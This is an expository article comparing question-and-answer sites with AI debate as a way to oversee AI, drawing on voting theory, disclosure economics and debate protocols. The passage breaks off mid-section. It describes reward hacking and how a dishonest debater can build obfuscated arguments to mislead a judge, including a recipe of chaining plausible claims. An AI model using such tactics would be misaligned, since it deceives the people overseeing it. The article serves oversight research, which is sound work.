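# What question-and-answer websites show about AI debate as a method of oversight

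## How question sites and AI debate work

A question site is a website where anyone can answer a posted question and readers vote on the answers. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask about code, is the largest in a network of question sites called Stack Exchange. AI debate is a protocol in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and it is still mainly a subject of research.

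Question sites and AI debate are both meant for someone who needs an answer, cannot work it out and often cannot check it. That person has to choose between competing answerers, who may be people or AI systems and who each want to be chosen. The choice settles which answer people rely on and rewards the answerer who gave it, with points on a website or with reward during AI training. It rewards knowledge when the people choosing can tell a good answer from a bad one, but otherwise it rewards whatever made the wrong answer look right, which gives answerers a reason to get better at making wrong answers convincing.

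### One question on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange started in 2008 with Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and grew into more than a hundred communities on subjects from mathematics to cooking. Answering is voluntary and open to anyone. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed the records of 250 communities up to September 2014. They found a median wait of 2.77 hours for the first answer and 4.47 hours for the answer that the asker eventually accepted. Questions received almost three answers on average, but about 10 percent received none and 42 percent received only one.

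Readers then vote on the answers. An upvote marks an answer as helpful and a downvote as unhelpful. An answer's score, shown beside it, is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The answer with the highest score appears at the top, and answers with equal scores appear in random order. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) points out that users cannot see who upvoted their posts. Voting is optional, and about a fifth of the answers on technical sites in Burghardt and colleagues' data had no votes.

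The asker, and only the asker, can also accept one answer, which marks it as the one they found most helpful. According to a post on Pets Meta Stack Exchange, where users of the network's site about pets discuss its rules, acceptance puts a green tick next to the answer and gives 15 points to the answerer and 2 to the asker. Acceptance records only the asker's experience. Site guidance reproduced in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) describes an accepted answer as one that "worked for him or her personally". Some askers never return to accept an answer, and others don't move the mark when a better answer arrives later. In technical communities, askers accepted an answer to 59 percent of questions.

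For years the accepted answer also appeared first, whatever its score. Stack Overflow dropped that rule and now sorts by score alone by default, so an accepted answer with three votes can appear below another with thirty. Stack Overflow announced the change on Meta Stack Exchange and offered it to the other sites in the network.

Users can also comment on an answer and edit its text. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a remark that a solution no longer works from version 3 onwards. Such remarks are the closest thing on the site to an opponent's reply in a debate, but the answerer and later voters can ignore them.

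Users also earn reputation points, mainly from votes on their posts, and these points bring status and privileges. An upvote on an answer is worth 10 points (*Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow*, 2018), and an upvote on a question is now worth 10 as well. That is a lot for a newcomer. The median asker in the sample of Wachs and colleagues had 15 points, so one upvote would raise their total by two thirds. An asker who badly wants an answer can also offer a bounty of 50 to 500 points from their own reputation (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, 2021).

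Reputation unlocks the right to comment, edit and vote, and at the highest levels many of the tools that moderators use. Users whose earlier answers earned votes thus gain some control over how the site treats later answers. The thresholds have changed, and when Stack Overflow (2026) presented a redesign in February, it said it had widened access to voting and comments. Reputation is also a public sign of expertise. Stack Overflow says users earn it by "convincing your peers that you know what you're talking about" (quoted by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues). Users can convince their peers without knowing the answer, so whether votes track correctness has to be tested.

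Under an older rule, Stack Exchange removed posts that were overly subjective or likely to start an argument. Its archive is useful for that purpose because it consists largely of questions that have a right answer, or at least a working one. The rule has loosened lately. On February 19, Stack Overflow (2026) extended a trial of opinion-based questions to all its users, moving away from what it called the "single right answer".

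Cornelißen reports 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, against 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. The decline began before AI assistants existed and sped up sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the company's 2026 survey, excerpted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64 percent of respondents reported visiting less often for simple questions, while some developers now visit to check answers that an AI gave them. The archive still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, by the count in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Most of what follows about voting on the site therefore describes people judging other people's answers when the site was busy. In June, Stack Overflow (2026) opened a trial exchange where AI agents share what they have learned.

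### One debate before a judge

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the field that studies how a weaker overseer can judge the work of a more capable AI system. Developers train AI models partly on human ratings, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings help only if they are accurate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, so cannot give the system useful feedback.

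Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, and each has an interest in exposing the other's mistakes. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a wrong answer when the opponent points it out, rather than find it alone. Theorists have worked out conditions under which honest argument should win. Each debater is still trying to win, however, and a listener at Michael's talk worried that training them to do so would teach them to lie and manipulate. Michael agreed that the incentive exists and relied on the other debater to point out any lies or manipulation.

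Many experiments use reading comprehension because it is an easy way to give debaters evidence that the judge cannot see, which researchers call an information asymmetry. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses this set-up for several of its tasks. A single debate in that style runs as follows.

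1. The experimenters take a multiple-choice question about the text and keep two options, the right answer and a wrong one picked at random. They assign one option to each debater.
2. Each debater reasons in private and then writes an argument. Only the argument reaches the judge.
3. The debaters may quote the text, and a software tool checks that each quotation really occurs in it. The judge can trust that the words are there, but not that a debater has chosen them fairly.
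4. Further rounds follow, in which the debaters can answer each other's points.
5. The judge reads the exchange and names one of the two options. A judge who merely guessed would be right half the time.

In a full training scheme, the verdict then becomes a reward, which is used to make winning behaviour more likely in later debates. Kenton and colleagues left out this step. They kept their models fixed and measured how often the judge was right, which they treated as a sensible first check. This limits what their results show, because the theoretical guarantees concern debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts. A judge who copes well with debaters that haven't been trained this way may struggle more with ones that have practised on that judge for a long time.

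For other tasks, including mathematics, logic and hard science questions, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge and debaters the same material and relied on the debaters' greater skill to create the gap between them. This is closer to a question site such as Stack Overflow, where a reader sees all the code in an answer but may still be unable to tell whether it is sound.

### Consultancy, choice of side and critics

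To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge may question this consultant before deciding. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a stand-in for the worst case of training on human feedback, where the people giving ratings cannot tell right from wrong. They concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat. An AI system in ordinary use would rarely argue for the wrong answer as often as for the right one.

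Letting the systems choose a side gives a fairer test. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and its opponent argues for the other. These setups measure whether the judge catches the system's own mistakes, rather than whether the judge can resist an advocate who was randomly assigned the wrong answer. That is closer to what an overseer needs, because a judge who approves a system's mistakes will train it to keep making them.

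Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a critic, a debater that assesses another system's answer instead of offering its own. One system, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a puzzle with coloured grids. The critic reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. The two then give two rounds of speeches, speaking at the same time so that neither can see the other's current speech before giving its own. The judge can see the problem and the solution throughout, and marks the solution right or wrong after the speeches. Because the critic may agree, the format does not force the two to argue over a correct solution.

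In this format, the verdict is meant to serve as a label for training. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong solution is worse than rejecting a good one, because approval teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. Question sites have a milder form of this imbalance. A correct answer without votes earns its author nothing, but a wrong answer with many votes goes to the top of the page, where others copy it.

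### The two systems side by side

| | Question site | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Any users who choose to answer; often only one does | Usually two AI systems, on sides that experimenters assign or the systems choose |
| Who judges | Many readers, one after another, and the asker | Usually one judge, a human or a weaker AI model |
| What the judge sees | The question, all answers in full, comments, current scores and each answerer's reputation | The question and the arguments; depending on the task, all of the evidence or only quotations from it |
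| Must rivals reply to each other? | No | Normally yes; a critic must at least take a position on the proposer's answer |
| What winning brings | A higher place on the page, reputation and privileges | A reward, if the verdict feeds into training; otherwise only a recorded win |
| Does anyone learn the truth later? | Sometimes, when the asker or a later reader tries the answer out | In experiments, yes, because researchers hold the right answers; in the intended use, often not |

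Site users choose which questions to answer. A programmer who does not know the answer to a question can skip it and lose nothing, so some bad answers are never posted. But a debater with an assigned side must make the best case it can, even if its answer is false. Site users also have motives besides points. Wachs and colleagues list practice, the hope of impressing employers and the satisfaction of helping, which give users some reason to be right even when nobody would notice an error.

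Site users have mixed motives, but training adjusts an AI debater only towards winning the judge's verdict, over many rounds. This creates a risk of reward hacking, which means learning to score well with the judge without doing the task better. For example, a debater might learn to produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can easily find. Site users can chase votes too, but each has limited hours and most have other work to do.

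Answerers on the site also compete less consistently than its reputation suggests. Going by the figures of Burghardt and colleagues, about half of all questions drew fewer than two answers. A reader who sees only one answer is roughly in the position of the judge in open consultancy, who hears one answerer argue for a freely chosen answer, without the opponent that debate guarantees. If the answer is wrong, the reader has to hope that somebody leaves a comment.

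The other large difference is in the judging. Voters on a site act one after another, and each sees a list sorted by earlier votes, with the scores shown beside the answers. This can cause position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in a list, and social influence, the effect of other people's visible votes or opinions on a person's own choice. A lone judge in a debate has no earlier votes to copy but can still show position bias, which Elasky and colleagues list among the known failings of AI models that act as judges.

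Having many voters can help a site reach the right answer, since their mistakes may cancel out, while a single judge's cannot. But the majority can also outvote an expert minority, the few members who know the right answer when most do not. On a site, this minority has to persuade enough voters to move an answer up the page, whereas an honest debater has to convince only one judge and is guaranteed a turn to speak.

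Evidence from question sites should therefore apply best to debates in which the systems choose their own answers and the judge sees the whole problem, and least to debates in which the systems are assigned answers about a text the judge has never read.

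## Theory of voting and of contests between answerers

Mathematicians and economists modelled votes and rival advisers long before question sites existed. Some of their models show when a crowd of voters can pick out the right answer. Others show how the hope of winning affects the behaviour of the people who supply the answers.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be far more reliable than the individual voters. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100 percent if p is above one half, but falls if p is below one half.

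Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 percent, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the calculation adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right:

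P(majority right) = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. The results for larger groups are as follows.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If each voter is clearly more likely to be right than wrong, the crowd's vote is very reliable. If each is only slightly more likely to be right, even a hundred votes improve accuracy little. If each is more likely to be wrong, the crowd does worse than any of its members would alone.

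The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both of Condorcet's conclusions, that bigger groups do better and that huge ones are almost never wrong, as controversial. Later theorists changed his assumptions and found cases where very large groups still make mistakes. The results depend heavily on voters being independent, which they aren't if they copy one another. Suppose each voter is right 60 percent of the time, but on 30 percent of questions everybody copies the first voter, and on the rest they vote independently. A majority vote among 11 people is then right 71 percent of the time instead of 75, and among 101 people about 87 percent instead of 98. Adding more voters cannot take the group past 88 percent, because the first voter alone decides the copied questions.

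Voters can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's votes, because some questions have a wrong answer that looks right to most people. Suppose one question in five is misleading in this way, and each voter is right 20 percent of the time on those questions and 70 percent of the time on the rest. Their average is still 60 percent. Eleven of them get 74 percent of all questions right, which is hardly worse than before, but 101 of them get only 80 percent, because the larger group gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong.

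The same example illustrates an objection that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, raise against this whole family of results. They argue that the two conditions Condorcet's guarantee needs at once, independent votes and competent voters, are in basic tension. Averaged over all the questions in the example, the voters are competent, but their votes are not independent because their mistakes cluster on the misleading questions. If each question is considered separately, the votes are independent, but the voters are not competent on the fifth of the questions that are misleading.

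On Stack Overflow, misleading questions might include those where the obvious code runs without error but gives a subtly wrong result. More votes would improve the outcome on most questions but worsen it on these.

### When to answer and how hard to try

Readers can vote only on the answers that people post, and the prize affects what people post and when. *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2009) models a single question on a site like Yahoo! Answers, where the asker gave most of the points to one best answer. Each user knows one relevant fact that no other user knows. The question stays open for a fixed number of rounds, and each user answers once, in a round of their choice, and can include everything that others have already posted. The asker closes the question once the posted information is worth enough to them, but users do not know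 that threshold. The asker then gives the prize to a user who answered in the latest round, since that answer contains the most information, and breaks ties at random.

How users behave depends on whether the facts are substitutes or complements. Facts are substitutes if each new one adds less than the one before. For example, someone looking for lunch in Times Square gains little from a second restaurant recommendation, since they can eat at only one. Facts are complements if each new one adds more. For someone planning a day in Boston, a walking route and a place to eat along it are worth more together than separately.

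The effect appears with just three users and two rounds. If all three answer in the same round, each wins a third of the time. Suppose first that the facts are complements, with one worth 1 to the asker, two worth 3 and all three worth 6. If two users answer in the first round and the third waits, the third wins whenever two facts don't satisfy the asker. This happens half the time, because two facts have half the full value, so waiting is better than answering with the others and winning a third of the time. If everyone waits, nobody gains by answering early, because one fact would satisfy the asker only one time in six. All three therefore wait until the last round.

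Now suppose the facts are substitutes, worth 3, 5 and 6. A user who waits wins one time in six, while a user who goes first when the others plan to wait wins half the time, so all three answer immediately. Jain and colleagues proved that, for any number of users competing for a single best-answer prize, there is only one equilibrium (a set of choices that no user can improve on by changing only their own). Everyone answers immediately if the facts are substitutes and waits until the end if they are complements.

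They also tried two other rules. One rewards several of the latest answerers equally. If two of the three users in the complements example win a prize, answering at once becomes an equilibrium, because each user then wins two thirds of the time, while a user who waits wins only half the time. But waiting together remains an equilibrium, and under this rule it becomes one for substitutes too. The asker may also have to reward many users. If ten users hold facts that are each worth twice as much as the last, the asker must reward at least six of them for early answering to be an equilibrium. The other rule divides the prize according to how much value each round added. Early answering remains the only equilibrium for substitutes, but the rule does not always make it a possible equilibrium for complements, and the asker has to assign a value to every contribution.

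Some evidence suggests that later answerers build on earlier ones. Jain and colleagues cite a study of Naver Knowledge-iN, a South Korean question site that let askers choose more than one best answer. In the site's section on the C++ programming language, askers chose the last answer 69 percent of the time and the next-to-last 51 percent. But askers would produce the same pattern if they stopped looking once they were satisfied.

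Stack Overflow awards reputation points for every upvote, so it is closer to the rule with several winners, while a bounty is closer to the single prize. However, the model assumes that every fact is true and that the asker knows what it is worth, so it covers how answerers delay or withhold facts but cannot show whether a false answer would win.

Contributors' effort matters as well as their timing. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content*, Ghosh and Hummel (2014) modelled a page that ranks contributions by their ratings, where contributors want attention and better contributions take more effort. As the available attention grows, even the worst contributions approach the best possible quality. A more equal rule, which shares attention proportionally, leads to lower quality when there is a lot of attention. Ranking gives contributors a reason to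 be slightly better than their neighbours, because a small lead can move them much higher on the page.

This supports sorting by score, as Stack Overflow does, at least for questions that many people read. But readers give the ratings, so contributors work on qualities that readers can recognise. Competition may also deter some of the most knowledgeable people. According to *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), the behaviour of established contributors puts newcomers at a disadvantage under both ranking and proportional sharing. A newcomer with the right answer may decide that posting it is not worth the trouble.

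### Rivals who can prove what they say

The economic case for rivalry starts by assuming that advisers want to win and do not care about the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competing parties will together reveal all the relevant information. They assumed the information is verifiable, meaning a party can hold it back but cannot fake it.

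A shrewd decision maker who knows the issues and what the parties want may not need competition. For example, a car seller may be able to prove to a buyer how good the car is. If the seller offers no proof, the buyer assumes that the car is worse than average, so sellers of above-average cars show their proof. The buyer then assumes that any car without proof is even worse, so sellers of the best remaining cars have a reason to show theirs too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain from showing proof.

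A judge in a debate is rarely so well placed, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. It helps most if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision maker then needs less knowledge and less suspicion. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Two debaters with opposite answers, one of them right, meet this condition by design, whereas a question site meets it only if someone who knows the answer decides to post.

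Opposed interests can also make the parties look harder for evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 result by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole, who compared hiring two opposed advocates with hiring one neutral investigator. Hiring the advocates is better when finding information takes effort that the employer cannot observe and pay depends only on the employer's decision.

These arguments depend heavily on verification. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on well-informed interested parties if lying would always leave them worse off. Code that a reader can run comes close to meeting this condition, as does a quotation that software has checked against the text. A claim that a proof is valid comes close only if the judge can follow the proof. In some models, including Battaglini (2002), cited by Gentzkow and Kamenica, rivals reveal everything through claims that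 nobody can check. But Battaglini showed only that such an equilibrium can exist when the question has several dimensions, which gives little assurance that real rivals would settle on it.

Rivals may prefer to say nothing even when any evidence they gave would be honest. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works for one patient in five. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug will work for them. If neither publishes, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34 percent, because some of the cautious patients now buy. If only one publishes, it sells to 20 percent and its rival sells to 40, because the patients who always buy choose the rival's drug when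 they learn that the first won't work for them. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing, though they would have learned more if the companies had colluded.

The problem disappears if each company can also publish tests of its rival's drug, because each then wants to expose the other. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed more generally that competition is certain to reveal at least as much as collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone can reveal as much information as all of them together. Users of a question site can challenge rival answers in comments but get little reward for it, while a critic in a debate has this as its only task.

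Gentzkow and Kamenica also assumed that evidence takes no money or effort to produce and that nobody can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. An obfuscated argument breaks the second assumption, because the existence of a flaw doesn't help a judge who cannot find it.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) drops the assumption that disclosure is free. In its model, each party may or may not have evidence, and cannot prove that it has none. If disclosing evidence is costly, adding a second party makes the first disclose less, and the decision maker can end up worse off even when the two want opposite verdicts. When a party whose evidence is only just worth disclosing stays silent, the decision maker thinks worse of its case than the evidence deserves. But the party expects whatever its rival discloses to correct part of that error on average, so it has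 less reason to disclose its own evidence.

When hiding evidence carries a penalty, such as a possible fine if an auditor discovers it, the effect reverses. The decision maker then thinks too well of a silent party, and that party again expects its rival's evidence to correct the mistake. This makes hiding less attractive, so each extra party makes the others disclose more. If hiding carries no penalty and disclosing carries no burden, a rival's presence does not change what a party discloses. Kartik and colleagues conclude that such penalties and burdens weaken one of the usual arguments for adversarial procedures in court. On a question site, the time it takes to write an answer is a burden on disclosure, so people who expect others to answer have a reason not to write one.

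### Experts who want to look good

Unlike the parties in those models, who care about a particular verdict, answerers on a question site often care more about seeming knowledgeable, which gives them a reason to agree with whoever is evaluating them. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found the same incentive in firms where supervisors cannot measure a worker's effort directly and instead compare the worker's findings with their own impression. Workers who are paid for a match will shade their findings towards what they think the supervisor believes. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up performance pay and keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

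Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, showed that the trouble can persist even if the evaluator eventually learns the truth. In their model, an expert receives private evidence and makes a report, and the evaluator later sees what was true and updates the expert's reputation.

Suppose everyone starts out 70 percent confident that answer A is right and B is wrong. An expert then finds evidence for B, of a kind that points to the right answer 60 percent of the time. A is still more likely, at 61 percent, so an expert who wants to turn out right will say A and keep quiet about the evidence for B. If three experts each found such evidence independently, the evaluator would hear all three say A, although their combined evidence makes B more likely, at 59 percent.

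In this simple case, the expert reports the evidence honestly only if the starting confidence in A lies between 40 and 60 percent. Better evidence widens this range, to between 20 and 80 percent if the evidence is right 80 percent of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium when evidence varies by degree. In their main examples, experts are tempted to move their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme report looks like the product of bad information. A rational evaluator allows for this and is not systematically misled, but learns less than the expert knows.

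Confidence in one's own ability weakens the pull and can reverse it, since a bold report may look like a sign of skill. Success may strengthen the pull again. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's (2025) model of repeated advice, experts with higher reputations require stronger private evidence, provided that failures reveal at least as much about an expert as successes do. If the same holds on Stack Overflow, its most trusted users have the most reason to be cautious.

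An adviser can also distort advice when they want nearly the same thing as the person they advise. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who helps someone choose one of several projects or none. The two agree about which project is best, but the adviser values choosing none less than the other person does. The adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better at first sight over one that would suit them both more, because the other person might reject the better one. An answerer who knows that the asker distrusts an unfamiliar method has a similar reason to suggest a familiar one.

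Rivalry between experts does not necessarily help. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who care about their standing relative to others behave as they would alone, as long as their evidence is independent and their rewards do not depend on a direct comparison of reputations. They did not analyze winner-take-all contests, which include debate, but noted that such contests might encourage experts to differ from one another.

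### Predictions for debate

| Mechanism | Favours truth when | Prediction for debate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | Each is right more than half the time and they rarely share mistakes | A panel of judges built from copies of one AI model gains little over a single copy |
| A prize for the best answer | Contributors gain nothing by waiting | Debaters may save a strong point for a speech that the opponent cannot answer |
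| Ranking by votes | Readers can recognise quality | A larger reward for winning improves whatever the judge responds to, correct or not |
| Rivals with evidence | The judge can check claims, each side can expose the other, and disclosure is cheap | An opponent helps most when the judge can test quotations or code, and least when arguments are too long to check |
| Experts seeking a reputation | The evaluator has no strong belief beforehand, or a correct one | Systems that choose their own answers drift towards what the judge already believes |

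The models of rivals and of reputation-seeking experts have different implications for who should choose the sides. If experimenters assign the answers, one debater must argue against what the judge already believes, so the judge will hear the case for an unpopular truth. If the systems choose, as in open debate, training on verdicts rewards the first debater for picking the answer that the judge finds plausible. How much the opponent then protects the judge depends on whether the judge can check the opponent's claims.

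The arguments in a debate would have to raise a single judge's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent to match the gain from adding ten independent voters in Condorcet's example. Arguments that mislead the judge more often than they help would lower accuracy, and adding more judges who heard the same arguments would not correct this.

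## Theory of debate before a limited judge

The economists' models suggest that rival advisers help most when the judge can check what they say. Debate is meant for cases where the full argument is too long or technical for the judge to check, so theorists have looked for rules that reduce a large dispute to one small claim the judge can check.

### Narrowing a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

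A complete case for either place would be a huge tree containing every argument, every reply and every reply to those replies. A debate follows only one branch, which the debaters choose. If both are strong players, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves in a game of Go can learn which of two professionals is stronger by counting the score at the end. This works only if refuting one point is enough to win. If Alice could answer Bali by switching to Hawaii, a debate would never settle the question, so under these rules she loses if she switches.

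Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob identifies a wrong count, and Alice must split that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Part that Bob disputes |
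|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 57 |

The judge has to add six pairs of small numbers and then check whether 57 is prime. Since 57 = 3 × 19, Alice loses. If she had given the true total and counts throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about 20 rounds.

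Irving and colleagues showed that perfect players in a debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE before a judge with limited working time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Counting primes is in PSPACE, because a computer can test the numbers one by one while remembering only the current number and the running total. The judge's working time has the same kind of limit, so without help the judge can solve only the problems in a class called P. With one adviser who supplies evidence, the judge can also settle those in NP, where a correct answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. PSPACE contains both classes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since they don't expect real AI systems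 to play perfectly on every such problem.

The amount that the judge must read also matters, because human attention is scarce. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (single ones or zeros) that a judge has to inspect. In their main method, Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob names one step as wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with a million steps, this is 23 bits, 20 for the step's number and 3 for its result and inputs. For a trillion steps, it is only 43 bits. The researchers proved that debates with this little reading can settle every problem in PSPACE. The judge cannot read much less than this, because if an answer depends on every part of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. These results assume that the debaters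 have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake about the disputed step.

### The assumption about lying

Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a hypothesis to test in each setting, not a theorem. For it to hold, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a lie, and the judge must recognise the flaw once the debate reaches it. Both are easy in the prime-counting example.

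The judge's task is harder in another of their examples, a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until their disagreement narrows to one simple inference. A judge with some mathematical training might be able to check that inference without knowing what all its terms mean. Alice cannot keep moving her objection to earlier lines, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, since nobody knew how well people can check logic stated in terms they don't understand.

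They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, states more directly that truthful arguments need a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

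*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported the first serious problem with debate, which fell on the honest debater. In trials where people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong somewhere though neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has found those primes, but a quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but cannot tell which. The opponent then splits whichever claim the honest debater disputes in the same way. After one wrong guess, the honest debater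 is disputing a true claim and will lose when the judge checks it.

The judge cannot easily tell which debater is honest. An honest debater can say that an obfuscated argument must contain an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound proof. Checking a single step rarely settles the matter, because every step in the sound proof is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

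Barnes and Christiano did not think that factoring would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that a proof about the test is far easier to check than a search for factors. The physics arguments worried them more because they found no feature that distinguished the dishonest ones. They also described a general recipe in which a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater makes sure the claim sounds like something an honest person would say, then defends it by repeating the process. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has either reached a true claim to defend or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

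They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. This excludes a lot of expert knowledge. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90 percent sure of something, yet the expert may be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system that has learned its own concepts from data could be in the same position.

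### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob either accepts the argument or names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob and the judge can also question separate copies of Alice that have not seen the rest of the exchange, so a dishonest Alice has to keep her answers consistent without knowing what the other copies have said.

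The protocol is efficient for both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only a little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a human rater checking a legal contract drafted by an AI system would see a few sentences, whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. The trick with RSA-2048 no longer works, because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

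People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that 75 percent of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 percent. Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument, so the proof assumes that slight changes in people's judgements would change the conclusion only slightly. The more sensitive the conclusion is to such changes, the more human judgements the protocol needs.

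The protocol's main limitation is that the whole argument must exist in a form that people could check and be short enough for Alice to write and Bob to read. An AI system that reached its answer through intuition, or through a calculation that would fill billions of pages if written out for people to read, could not use the protocol. Both debaters must also predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are wrong about some of the steps.

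### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that returns to narrowing. Alice, the prover, supplies the argument. Bob, the estimator, says how likely its parts are to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. A debate runs as follows.

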